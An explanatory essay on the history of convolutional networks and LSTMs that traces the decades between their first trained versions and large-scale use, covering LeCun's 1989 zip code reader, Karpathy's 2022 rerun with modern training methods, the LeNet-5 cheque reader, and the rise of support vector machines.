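# Why convolutional networks and LSTMs waited decades for large-scale use

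## The two gaps and what might explain them

Convolutional networks and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) are artificial neural networks, the kind of computer program behind most of today's AI. Researchers trained and published both in the twentieth century, but neither became a standard tool across its field until the 2010s.

A convolutional network scans an image with small filters that stay the same at every position. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1989) described one that read digits from American mail. Twenty-three years later, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, a far larger network trained on 1.2 million photographs. AlexNet won that year's ImageNet contest in image recognition by a wide margin, and most computer vision researchers soon switched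 to convolutional networks.

An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence, such as a sentence, step by step and carries an internal state forward. It adds a memory cell with gates that control what enters and leaves. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the design and tested it on artificial data. Nineteen years later, Google rebuilt its translation service around LSTMs. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) announced that the new system handled every machine translation from Chinese to English on Google Translate, about 18 million a day.

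A neural network's architecture is the pattern of connections between its units, chosen before training. The gap for an architecture is the number of years between its first published trained version and its first large-scale use. People cite such gaps as precedents when they argue about how fast a new AI architecture could spread. For instance, Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, that most of the five years between the transformer (the 2017 architecture behind current chatbots) and ChatGPT were spent scaling up. He thinks a successor could skip that wait because the big laboratories already have the computers.

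### Neural networks in brief

A neural network consists of simple units, which its designer arranges in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through an activation function f, a fixed curve:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Without the curve, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing. In a digit reader, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel and the last has ten units, one per digit. The architecture stays fixed during training while the weights change, so the weights hold whatever the network has learned.

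Training usually starts from random weights. The program shows the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. That direction is harder to find for weights in the middle layers, because they affect the output only through the layers after them. Backpropagation solves this with the chain rule of calculus. It calculates how the error depends on the last layer's weights, uses that result to do the same for the layer before, and continues back to the input, covering every weight in one backward pass.

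The backward signal can fade as it passes through the layers. Many early networks used the sigmoid activation function, an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds one quarter, and backpropagation multiplies the signal by that slope at each layer. After five layers the signal shrinks to a thousandth or less, unless large weights compensate. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), another activation function, passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its slope is one for positive inputs.

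A different problem is overfitting. A network with many weights and few training examples can memorise the examples and then do badly on new ones. Data augmentation makes extra examples by shifting, distorting or recolouring the existing ones. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely on memorised details.

All this arithmetic consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which splits easily into independent pieces. An ordinary processor (CPU) has a few fast cores that are good at varied instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip built for video games, has hundreds of weaker cores working in parallel. Dive into Deep Learning's *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)*, a textbook chapter, explains that power consumption grows roughly with the square of clock speed, so the power used by one fast core can run sixteen cores at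 a quarter of the speed, which together do four times the work. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) put the speedup from GPUs in neural network training at a factor of 50 or more.

### Where each gap starts and ends

The convolutional idea is older than 1989. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980), a researcher at the laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built a network based on the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel's model of the visual cortex. It alternated two kinds of layer. The first kind contained S-cells, each of which detected a small feature such as a corner. S-cells were arranged in planes, and all the cells in a plane had the same input weights, shifted in position, which is the defining property of a convolutional network. The second kind contained C-cells, each of which responded if any S-cell in a small neighbourhood did, so a pattern could move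 a little without changing the response. After three such pairs of layers, each of the 24 final cells took input from the whole image.

Fukushima trained the network without backpropagation and without giving it the right answers. For each pattern, the training procedure picked the S-cells with the largest outputs, strengthened the connections that had fed them, and copied the change to every other cell in the same plane. The test images were 16 by 16 pixels. After seeing the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, the network had one final cell for each digit, which responded wherever the digit appeared and despite mild distortion. The network could also learn all ten digits, but only with careful tuning. Fukushima suspected that 24 planes per layer were too few, but the computer didn't have enough memory to try more.

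Nine years later, in 1989, LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher, wrote in Communications of the ACM that convolutional networks as people now know them began with that step. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, prefers 1979, the year of Fukushima's first reports, and adds that Alex Waibel combined convolution with backpropagation for speech in 1987. Schmidhuber co-invented the LSTM and concedes an apparent conflict of interest, but anyone can check these publication dates. For a question about adoption, 1989 is the better starting point because the networks that spread in the 2010s combined convolution with backpropagation, and the neocognitron could not be trained toward answers its designer chose.

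The end date is harder to settle, because large-scale use can mean either training on the largest data and hardware of the day or serving millions of people. AlexNet meets the first definition because of its data, though it was trained on only two gaming cards. Convolutional networks met the second much earlier. Banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques by the mid-1990s, and at one point the networks read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

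The start of the LSTM's gap is fairly secure. The gap ends earlier if it is measured to Google's use of LSTMs in speech recognition rather than translation. In September 2015, *Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015) announced LSTM models for voice search and for dictation on Android phones. The month before, *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015) had dated the first launch of LSTMs in Android's recogniser to May 2012. But *Google voice search*, which Beaufays co-wrote, described the 2012 change as a move to deep neural networks and LSTMs as a later improvement. The 2012 date is probably a mistake, though LSTMs may well have gone into service some time before September 2015.

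| Architecture | Start | End | Kind of large-scale use | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 1980, neocognitron | 2012, AlexNet | Training | 32 |
| Convolutional | 1989, zip code reader | 2012, AlexNet | Training | 23 |
| Convolutional | 1980, neocognitron | Mid-1990s, cheque readers | Service | About 15 |
| Convolutional | 1989, zip code reader | Mid-1990s, cheque readers | Service | About 6 |
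| LSTM | 1997, first paper | 2016, Google translation | Service | 19 |
| LSTM | 1997, first paper | 2015, Google voice search | Service | 18 |

The LSTM gap changes little with how it is measured, while the convolutional gap can be five times as long by one measure as by another. The usual figures, 23 years for convolutional networks and 19 for LSTMs, also mix the two senses of large-scale use, because AlexNet was a training result and Google Translate was a service. Counting only services, convolutional networks took about six years and LSTMs eighteen or nineteen. A good explanation of the convolutional case therefore has to cover why the architecture succeeded quickly on cheques but took most of two decades more to succeed on photographs.

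### Five candidate explanations

**Datasets were too small.** Photographs vary far more than digits do, and a network large enough to cope with them overfits on a few thousand examples. Caltech 101, a standard 2000s dataset, had 9,000 images. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group released in 2009, had 14 million. Li and the graduate student Jia Deng had worked out that student labellers would need more than 18 years to build it, but hiring workers through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks cut that to two years. Building a dataset on this scale was therefore impractical before web image search and cheap remote labour became available.

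**Too little computing power.** Hooker (2020) gives the best-known version of this argument in *The Hardware Lottery*: research ideas often win because they suit the hardware and software of their time, and neural networks suited CPUs badly. A CPU fetches data from memory through a narrow channel, which slows the multiplication of large tables of numbers. LeCun's group had a seven-layer network by 1998, so Hooker overstates the case in writing that training networks of many layers on CPUs "simply wasn't possible". The stronger argument is that the 1998 network was small, with 60,000 weights to AlexNet's 60 million. LeCun also wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that the available hardware and software had greatly influenced progress.

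**Missing training methods.** Dive into Deep Learning lists several training methods that the 1990s lacked: good rules for setting the starting weights, better variants of gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights), activation functions that do not flatten out, and effective remedies for overfitting. But Schmidhuber's chronology credits Fukushima with ReLUs (one such activation function) in 1969 and Stephen Hanson with a forerunner of dropout (a remedy for overfitting) in 1990. If so, some of the methods existed but few people used them, perhaps because they bring little benefit in small networks.

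**Missing architectural ideas.** This explanation looks weak for convolutional networks. Malik judged that the main design features of deep learning had not changed since the 1980s, and AlexNet had only one more layer than LeCun's 1998 network. The explanation seems stronger for translation. Le and Schuster listed several additions from the two years before the launch, including attention, a mechanism that lets the network draw on the most relevant input words as it produces each output word. Those additions still did not make the system fast enough for Google Translate, and the launch also depended on Google's own chips.

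**Disbelief.** In the 1990s and 2000s, Malik recalled, researchers joked that the words "neural networks" in a title lowered a paper's chances at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) traces the distrust further back, to a proof by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert that shallow networks cannot do complex tasks. Schmidhuber disputes that story and points to work on deep networks that continued through the 1960s and 1970s, much of it outside the English-speaking world. The proof also dates from 1969 and did not stop the revival of the 1980s, so it explains little about a gap that begins in 1989. Malik was sceptical because neural networks had not beaten hand-designed methods on the datasets that vision researchers used, and told Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, that only such a result would convince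 them. This disbelief may have been more a result of the other shortages than a separate cause.

### Telling the explanations apart

It may not make sense to divide the 23 years among the explanations. Hooker invokes the opening of *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike, to argue that success needs every ingredient at once, so lacking any one is enough for failure. If that is right, large-scale use had to wait for whichever ingredient arrived last. Four kinds of evidence can still narrow down the explanations.

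In a rerun, a researcher rebuilds an old system and swaps in one modern ingredient at a time. If new training methods reduce the error while the data and the network's size stay fixed, then a shortage of methods was holding the old system back. But a modern researcher already knows which methods work, so a rerun measures how much they help and gives little evidence of how hard they were to find on slow machines.

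An ablation instead removes one component from a successful system and measures how much performance drops. The result depends on the rest of the system. Dropout may matter a great deal to a network with 60 million weights and hardly at all to one with 60,000.

Compute arithmetic estimates how long a training run would have taken in a given year by dividing its number of calculations by the speed of the chips then on sale. Understanding AI's history puts AlexNet's graphics cards at hundreds of times the speed of a CPU. Even if they were only 100 times faster, a week of training on the cards would take nearly two years on a CPU. Such arithmetic can show that a particular run was out of reach in 1995, but a smaller run might have been good enough to persuade people.

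Nvidia announced CUDA, the software that opened its graphics chips to general programming, in 2006. ImageNet followed in 2009, and the first contest on it was held in 2010. Older methods won that year and the next, and no team entered a deep neural network until Hinton's did in 2012. By these dates, disbelief and the work of putting the pieces together account for at most three years after the last large ingredient arrived. But disbelief could also have delayed the ingredients themselves. In 2007, a few months into the ImageNet project, a mentor told Li that the idea had gone "way too far".

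## The zip code reader of 1989 and its rerun with modern methods

The long wait for large-scale use of convolutional networks starts at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, where LeCun's group trained a network to read digits from real mail. The US Postal Service supplied 9,298 handwritten digits from envelopes that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. Its contractors had already found the zip code on each envelope and separated the digits, which included some steps the group considered very hard, so the network only had to identify one digit at a time. The group shrank each digit to 16 by 16 pixels, with grey levels from −1 to 1, and used 7,291 digits for training and 2,007 for testing.

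The laboratory had already tried using neural networks to read zip codes. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) described a system that combined a network with classical techniques, and its designers chose the weights in the first few layers by hand. The 1989 network learned all of its weights through backpropagation.

### Two papers and two networks

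The group published two easily confused networks at about the same time. LeCun and colleagues described one in *Neural Computation*, in the paper that starts the 23-year count. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) presented the other at NIPS, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. They made the conference network by pruning one with four times as many parameters, using Optimal Brain Damage, which deletes a network's least important weights. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. They include weights and biases, which are constants that units add to their weighted sums.

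| | Journal network | Conference network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9,760 | 2,578 |
| Connections | 64,660 | 98,442 |
| Training digits | 7,291 handwritten | 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed |
| Passes through the training digits | 23 | 30 |
| Training time | 3 days on a Sun-4/260 workstation | About 3 days on a SPARCstation 1 workstation |
| Test error | 5.0%, handwritten only | 3.4%, handwritten and printed |
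| Handwritten digits rejected to reach 1% error | 12% | 9% |

The two test errors are not directly comparable, because the conference network's test set included 700 printed digits, all of which the network got right. Its 3.4% error rate is about 92 mistakes, or 4.6% of the handwritten digits, which is only slightly better than the journal network's 5.0%.

The last row matters more for a post office, which can pass doubtful digits to a human clerk. The conference network rejected a digit if its strongest output was too weak, its second strongest was too strong, or the two were too close. LeCun and colleagues set those thresholds using the test digits, so the 9% is probably a little optimistic. The journal network's 12% comes from *Additional Applications of Backpropagation*, a set of Harvey Mudd College lecture slides.

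### Convolution step by step

The conference network is easier to follow. Its input is a 28 by 28 grid of numbers, with the 16 by 16 digit in the middle and a blank border around it.

A filter is a small grid of weights, here 5 by 5. The first unit of the first layer covers the block of 25 pixels in the top left corner. It multiplies each pixel by the matching weight, adds up the products and a bias, and puts the sum through an S-shaped curve. Suppose the weights are 4 down the middle column and −1 everywhere else, with ink at +1, blank paper at −1 and no bias. A vertical stroke through the middle of the block then gives a sum of 40, while an all-blank or all-ink block gives 0, so the filter detects vertical strokes. The real network learned its weights through training instead of having them set by hand.

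The next unit covers the block one pixel to the right and uses the same 25 weights and bias. There are 24 positions across and 24 down, so 576 units share 26 parameters. Their outputs form a 24 by 24 grid called a feature map, which shows where in the image the feature occurs. Sliding one set of weights across an input like this is a convolution. The first layer has four filters, which produce four feature maps, for a total of 2,304 units and 104 parameters.

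A subsampling layer then divides each map into 2 by 2 blocks and averages each block, which leaves a 12 by 12 map. The averaging is meant to discard some information about exact position, so the average changes only a little if the writer's pen lands a pixel further left. C-cells did a similar job in Fukushima's neocognitron.

The network then repeats both steps. Twelve new filters each scan one or two of the shrunken maps in 5 by 5 blocks, producing twelve 8 by 8 maps, which averaging reduces to 4 by 4. Because the earlier maps have shrunk, each unit in this second convolutional layer depends on a 14 by 14 patch of the original image. That patch covers most of a digit, so the unit can respond to combinations of strokes. Each of the ten output units takes a weighted sum of all 192 numbers in the final maps, and the highest output determines the predicted digit. The output layer has 1,930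 of the network's 2,578 parameters.

The journal network did the same thing more crudely. Its first layer had twelve filters that moved two pixels at a time, which shrank the maps without averaging. The group had judged that separate averaging layers would take too much computation. In *LeNet-1*, the programmer raphaelsenn (2025) counted the journal network's parameters by layer: 1,068 and 2,592 in the two convolutional layers, 5,790 in a fully connected layer of 30 units, and 310 in the output layer. Most of the parameters were therefore in the 30-unit layer, where units share no weights.

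### Why shared weights need fewer examples

If each of the 2,304 units in the conference network's first layer took input from all 784 points of the grid, the layer would need 1.8 million parameters, to be set from fewer than 10,000 training digits. Restricting each unit to its own 5 by 5 block cuts that to 59,904, and sharing the weights cuts it to 104. The layer still carries out all of the nearly 60,000 multiplications and additions, so sharing leaves fewer parameters to train but doesn't reduce the computation needed to run the network.

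To prevent overfitting, LeCun and colleagues designed the network with as few free parameters as possible without reducing its computing power too much.

Sharing also lets the network learn more from each example. Backpropagation works out how the error depends on a shared weight at each of the 576 positions, adds up the results and changes the weight once. Training on a stroke in the top left corner therefore improves the detection of similar strokes everywhere. Without sharing, the training set would have to include every kind of stroke in every place.

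LeCun had already tested the idea on a toy problem. He drew 120 digits with a mouse and shifted each into four positions, which gave 480 images, 320 for training and 160 for testing. Five networks all learned the training images perfectly but differed widely on the test:

- A network with an ordinary hidden layer and 3,214 parameters got 87.0% right.
- A network with local blocks but no sharing got 88.5% right with 1,226 parameters.
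- A network with two convolutional layers got 98.4% right with 1,060 parameters.

The last two networks had almost the same number of parameters, so parameter count can't explain the difference between them, and weight sharing itself seems to have helped. But the test favored convolution, which is best at tolerating shifts, because most of the test images were probably shifted copies of drawings in the training set.

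The convolutional network's advantage on digits shrank with more data. In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues (1995) compared several methods on MNIST, a larger set they had assembled from digits collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. With 60,000 training digits, the conference network (by then called LeNet 1) had a test error of 1.7%. A fully connected network with about 123,300 weights reached 1.6%, though on images straightened beforehand. The researchers found it "somewhat of a mystery" that such a large network did not overfit more. So weight sharing helped most when data was scarce, at least on small, centred digits.

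### The 2022 rerun

In *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), Andrej Karpathy, a former head of computer vision at Tesla, rebuilt the journal network and then improved it with methods developed since. The original training run showed the network 167,693 digits, counting repeats, and took three days. The rebuilt version trained in about 90 seconds on a fanless laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster.

Karpathy had to guess two details of the original network. LeCun and colleagues had declined to say which first-layer maps fed which second-layer maps, and their formula for the starting weights seemed to have lost some symbols in the surviving file. He also replaced their optimiser, a version of Newton's method, with plain gradient descent, because they had not thought their method made learning much faster. For data he took digits from MNIST, shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels and randomly drew 7,291 for training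 and 2,007 for testing, as many as in the original. The rebuilt network had a test error of 4.09%, against 5.0% in 1989.

Karpathy then made four changes, each on top of the one before.

Training the 1989 network pushed each output toward +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others by penalising the squared difference. Karpathy replaced this with the modern softmax loss, which turns the ten outputs into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the right digit. The network then classified every training digit correctly, but its test error rose slightly.

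AdamW, an optimiser from the 2010s, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. It also pulls all the weights slightly toward zero, which discourages overfitting.

Karpathy augmented the data by shifting the training images by up to one pixel in each direction. More varied images take longer to learn, so he raised the number of passes through the training set from 23 to 60, after checking that extra passes alone gave no substantial gain.

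Dropout randomly switched off a quarter of the inputs to the largest layer. It works badly with the original S-shaped activation function, so Karpathy replaced that function with ReLU throughout. ReLU alone made little difference, so he credited most of the improvement to dropout.

He also tried giving the network about seven times as much data, first with the 1989 methods and then with all the modern ones.

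| Version | Training digits | Passes | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, on zip code digits | 7,291 | 23 | 5.00% |
| Rebuilt, on MNIST digits | 7,291 | 23 | 4.09% |
| Softmax loss added | 7,291 | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW added | 7,291 | 23 | 3.59% |
| Shifted images added | 7,291 | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and ReLU added | 7,291 | 80 | 1.59% |
| Rebuilt, more data only | 50,000 | 100 | 2.74% |
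| All methods and more data | 50,000 | Not stated | 1.25% |

Better training methods reduced the network's mistakes from 82 to 32, or by about 60%, without more data or a larger network. The network would have read digits just as fast. Karpathy estimated that the longer training would have extended the 1989 run from three days to almost twelve, though scaling by the number of passes gives about ten and a half.

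The total fall from 82 mistakes to 32 is far too large to be chance, but the smaller steps in the table are less certain. With 2,007 test digits, chance alone can easily move an error rate near 4% by 0.4 percentage points. Later reruns of the 1989 recipe on MNIST digits also vary. Raphaelsenn got 4.93%, and an undated web demonstration, *LeCun 1989 CNN*, got 4.19% after 27 seconds of training. That difference is as large as the gain from AdamW.

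### Would the gains have held in 1989?

The original digits may still be available, although Karpathy believed they had been lost and used MNIST instead. R Documentation's *zip.train* describes a set of digits from US mail with the same split, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing, which anyone can get with the free statistics software R. The set's images are deslanted (straightened), a step LeCun and colleagues did not mention when they described how they prepared the conference network's data, so the images may not match the 1989 inputs pixel for pixel. They would still be a better stand-in than MNIST, which raphaelsenn and the web demonstration also used.

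The choice matters because the real mail was harder. According to LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, the automatic cutting had damaged about 2% of the test digits, or about 40, for instance by leaving only the vertical part of a 7, which then looked like a mislabelled 1. The journal network made 102 mistakes, and a 60% cut would leave about 40, so a network would have had to get nearly every undamaged digit right to match Karpathy's improvement on the real mail. Two people who took the same test got 2.5% of the digits wrong on average. Modern methods might have halved the 1989 error and brought it to the human level, but a 60% cut looks optimistic.

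Karpathy also judged every change by its effect on the same 2,007 test digits, so a little of the gain may come from choosing changes that happened to suit those digits. Hindsight was a bigger advantage, because someone in 1989 would have had to find the methods by experiment, at three days or more per run. Twenty runs take half an hour on Karpathy's laptop but would have taken two months on the 1989 workstation. The shortage of training methods was therefore probably due in part to a shortage of computing power.

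At least one of the methods was already known. Shifting the images gave the largest gain in the table, 1.4 of the 2.5 percentage points. LeCun had shifted his mouse-drawn digits in the same way for the toy problem, though Karpathy did not see the method in the 1989 paper and wondered if it was a more recent invention. By 1995 LeCun's group was training a larger network on distorted copies of MNIST digits. On the mail digits, 60 passes instead of 23 would have taken about eight days instead of three. The extra time may have put the group off, or they may not have thought of shifting those images.

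More data would have given much of the same improvement. In Karpathy's rerun, seven times the data cut the error by a third with no new methods. Added to the modern methods, it gave only a small further gain, from 1.59% to 1.25%. The gains overlap because shifted images, dropout and extra data all reduce overfitting. The conference network also suggests that more data could make up for older methods. LeCun's group trained it on 60,000 digits and got 1.7% error on MNIST, close to the 1.59% that Karpathy got with modern methods and 7,291 digits. The comparison is rough because the networks and test digits were different. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues wrote that they had been "starved for training data" on the zip codes.

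### The need for a bigger computer

After dropout, Karpathy found no more easy improvements. Weight normalisation, another modern training method, gave no substantial gain. He also tried a tiny vision transformer, a much newer kind of network for images, with about as many parameters and calculations as the 1989 network, and it did worse. This is some evidence against the idea that convolutional networks were held back by their design, though only at this very small size.

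Karpathy concluded that further gains would probably have to come from a larger network, and that a researcher sent back to 1989 with everything known in 2022 would soon have been stuck without "a bigger computer". He did not train a larger version himself, but the Bell Labs results support the claim. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues found that the conference network was too small to make full use of MNIST. A successor with about 17,000 parameters cut the error from 1.7% to 1.1%, but it took two weeks to train on a SPARCstation 10, compared with half a week for the conference network.

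A larger network would also have run more slowly after training. The group ran the finished conference network on a board with a signal-processing chip, plugged into a personal computer with a video camera. The system read 10 to 12 digits a second, and the network alone could classify more than 30. A network ten times as large would have classified about three a second on the same chip. Better training methods don't slow the finished network, which makes them more attractive for a working product than a larger network.

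Graphics chips would not have helped much at this scale. Karpathy ran the network on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, and training was slower than on the laptop's ordinary processor. The network is too small to keep a GPU's many cores busy, especially when it trains on one digit at a time. He thought processing all the digits together could make training about 100 times faster, but that would require changing the training procedure.

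Modern methods such as residual connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past some of the layers) mostly help keep much larger networks stable during training, so a rerun with 9,760 parameters can't measure their benefit. AlexNet had about 6,000 times as many parameters. The rerun is good evidence that better training methods could have made a digit reader more accurate in 1989. It is much weaker evidence about photographs, which required large networks and where most of the delay in using convolutional networks remains to be explained.

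## The bank cheque reader and the shift to other methods, 1990 to 2005

During the 1990s the Bell Labs group built larger convolutional networks, and banks began using them to read cheques. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described the best known of these networks, LeNet-5, and the cheque reader built around it.

LeNet-5 extends the design of the 1989 networks. Its input is a 32 by 32 image with the digit in the middle.

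| Layer | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 5 by 5 filters | 6 maps, 28 by 28 | 156 |
| Averaging | 6 maps, 14 by 14 | 12 |
| Convolution, 5 by 5 filters | 16 maps, 10 by 10 | 1,516 |
| Averaging | 16 maps, 5 by 5 | 32 |
| Convolution, 5 by 5 filters | 120 numbers | 48,120 |
| Fully connected | 84 numbers | 10,164 |
| Comparison with stored patterns | 1 distance per character | None at first |

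The network has 60,000 parameters, four fifths of them in the layer of 120 units. In an unusual last step, it compares the 84 numbers it has computed with a stylised picture of each character and chooses the closest. The designers drew these pictures on a grid of 7 by 12 dots, each with a value of +1 or −1. Characters that look alike, such as the letter O and a zero, have similar pictures, so a later program that knows the context can correct a mix-up between them.

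LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on the 60,000 digits of MNIST and tested it on 10,000 others. Twenty passes through the data took two to three days on one 200 MHz processor, and the test error levelled off at 0.95% after about ten. They also trained it on 15,000 and 30,000 digits, and the error fell each time the training set grew. They then added 540,000 copies of the training digits, distorted by shifting, scaling, squeezing and slanting, and the error dropped to 0.8%, or 82 mistakes. The gain came from more varied examples, since the number of training steps stayed the same and training used each image only about twice.

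### What LeNet-5 would have required in 1989

LeCun and colleagues wrote that they did not consider building such a network in 1989 because it would have needed several weeks of training and more data than they had.

The journal network took three days to train on a 1989 workstation. LeNet-5 has more than five times as many connections, and ten passes through MNIST amount to about 3.6 times as many digits as that run used. If training time grows in proportion to both, training LeNet-5 for ten passes on the same workstation would have taken about eight weeks.

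But twenty passes through the few digits the group had in 1989 would have taken only about two weeks, which was slow but possible. The shortage of data was probably a stricter limit than computing time, because of overfitting. LeCun and colleagues wrote that they had matched the size of the small network in their conference paper to the data available.

### Reading a whole cheque

Recognising single digits is only part of reading a cheque. The program first has to find the amount, which it can confuse with the date or the cheque number, and then decide where one character ends and the next begins.

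The Bell Labs reader postponed deciding where the amount was and how to divide it into characters. It picked out several areas that might contain the amount and cut the ink in each into pieces, deliberately making more cuts than necessary. LeNet-5 then scored every plausible grouping of neighbouring pieces against 95 printable characters and a "rubbish" class for badly cut fragments. This produced many possible readings, each with a penalty for every doubtful step. The program used a grammar of valid amounts to remove readings that made no sense, then chose the remaining one with the lowest total penalty. If the penalties left too much doubt, it sent the cheque to a human operator.

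The option to reject a cheque made the reader useful before it was perfect. Banks considered such a system worth buying if it read half the cheques correctly and got no more than 1% wrong, leaving the rest to people. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the new reader got 82% right and 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Its predecessor got 68% right, also with 1% wrong. LeCun and colleagues attributed the improvement to a larger network with more training data, better use of the grammar, and a design that made the system easier to adjust.

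NCR, a bank-machine maker that AT&T had bought, sold the system. LeCun later recalled that a French bank, Crédit Mutuel de Bretagne, had used an early version in cash machines in 1994. LeCun and colleagues dated its use in several American banks to June 1996. They put the volume at several million cheques a day in their abstract but millions a month in their introduction. The daily figure fits better with LeCun's recollection, in his 2019 lecture, that the system read between 10% and 20% of all American cheques by the late 1990s.

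By either figure, this was real industrial use within a decade of the first trained network. Conditions were unusually good because the images were small, a large market justified the cost of labelling examples, and human operators handled the hard cases. LeCun said in the same lecture that few tasks at the time justified collecting a large labelled dataset.

### Support vector machines

The support vector machine (SVM), which drew researchers away from neural networks, came from the same laboratory. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalled comparing neural networks with older methods in Paris in 1989. She then joined the Bell Labs group, where Bernhard Boser programmed an algorithm by Vladimir Vapnik in 1991. Adding the kernel trick turned that algorithm into the SVM.

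An SVM learns to separate two classes, such as images of 3s and 8s. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. Many boundaries may separate the two sets of points, and the SVM uses the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest points on either side. Those nearest points, called support vectors, are the only ones that determine the boundary.

A flat boundary is too simple for handwriting. One remedy is to add products of pixels as extra dimensions, so that the boundary can depend on combinations of pixels. But a 20 by 20 image has more than a billion different products of four pixels. The kernel trick gets the same boundary without computing them:

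score(x) = c₁(x·s₁)ᵈ + c₂(x·s₂)ᵈ + … + b

Here x is the new image, s₁, s₂ and so on are the support vectors, and c₁, c₂ and b are numbers set in training. The term x·s₁ multiplies the matching pixels of two images and adds up the results. Raising it to the power d has the same effect as comparing the images on every product of d pixels. The sign of the score gives the class.

Researchers liked the theory behind this. Theoretical and experimental work suggested that the gap between a method's error on new examples and its error on training examples roughly follows a formula:

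test error − training error ≈ k(h/P)ᵃ

P is the number of training examples, k is a constant, a lies between 0.5 and 1, and h is the method's capacity, which measures how complicated a pattern it can fit. A wide margin keeps the capacity low even in a space with a billion dimensions, so Vapnik's theory gave a reason to expect an SVM to do well on new data. Training an SVM is also a standard optimisation problem with no false solutions to get stuck in. Neural networks had neither advantage, and LeCun and colleagues conceded that it was unclear why training them so rarely got stuck.

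SVMs were also accurate. LeCun and colleagues compared them with many other methods on MNIST. Each error rate has an uncertainty of about 0.1 percentage points, and some of the calculation counts below follow from ratios they gave.

| Method | Test error | Multiply-adds to read one digit |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, 1,000 hidden units | 4.5% | About 800,000 |
| Plain SVM | 1.1% to 1.4% | About 14 million |
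| Reduced-set SVM | 1.1% | About 650,000 |
| Virtual SVM | 0.8% to 1.0% | About 28 million |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% | About 400,000 |
| LeNet-5 with distorted copies | 0.8% | About 400,000 |
| Three smaller LeNets combined, with distorted copies | 0.7% | About 450,000 |

The plain SVM had no built-in knowledge of images, so it would have done just as well if the pixels of every image had been scrambled in the same way. A convolutional network, by contrast, depends on neighbouring pixels staying together. The virtual SVM used some knowledge of images by training on slightly altered copies of its support vectors. Its best result equalled LeNet-5's, but it needed about 70 times as much calculation to read a digit. The reduced-set version removed most of that disadvantage but was slightly less accurate.

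A researcher in 1998 could therefore reasonably have preferred SVMs. They were new, LeCun and colleagues expected them to improve, and they could be applied to problems that didn't involve images. Convolutional networks were ahead mainly in speed, which mattered more to a bank than to a researcher.

### The break-up of AT&T

In 1996 AT&T split into three companies. LeCun recalls that the researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers who had turned their networks into products went to Lucent, and the product group went to NCR. AT&T's lawyers also gave NCR the researchers' two patents on convolutional networks, although he says nobody at NCR knew what a convolutional network was. He gave this account in an interview with Tom Mitchell for the podcast *Machine Learning* and in a Twitter thread preserved in flyingpenguin's *ConvNets Patent by AT&T Bell Labs*.

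LeCun became head of a department and decided to stop working on machine learning. He and Léon Bottou, a co-author of the 1998 paper, developed DjVu, a format for putting scanned documents on the web. He returned to neural networks only after leaving AT&T in early 2002, and became a professor at New York University in 2003.

The patents were probably a smaller obstacle than they seem from the thread. LeCun resumed his research five years before they expired in 2007, hoping that NCR would not notice, and it did not. Losing the engineers and the product probably did more damage, because it removed the commercial reason for the work. LeCun gave another motive in the thread, which was that neural networks were becoming unpopular anyway.

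Outsiders could not easily take over the work because the group had written its own software for building networks, in a home-made dialect of the programming language Lisp. According to LeCun's lecture, the software became open source only in 2002, when few people were still interested.

### Out of fashion

Accounts differ on when interest faded. In his lecture, LeCun dates the change to the mid-1990s. But the historian Thomas Haigh, who was a student in Manchester at the time, wrote in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that computer scientists then found neural networks new and exciting. Both may be right, since university courses can take up a subject just as its specialists are leaving it.

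In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), the Microsoft researchers Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote that neural networks had fallen out of favour over the previous five years. In 2000 the organisers of the NIPS conference had pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while papers on SVMs were more likely to be. The joke that Malik remembered therefore had data to support it. The correlation doesn't prove that reviewers were unfair, because the strongest researchers may have moved to newer subjects.

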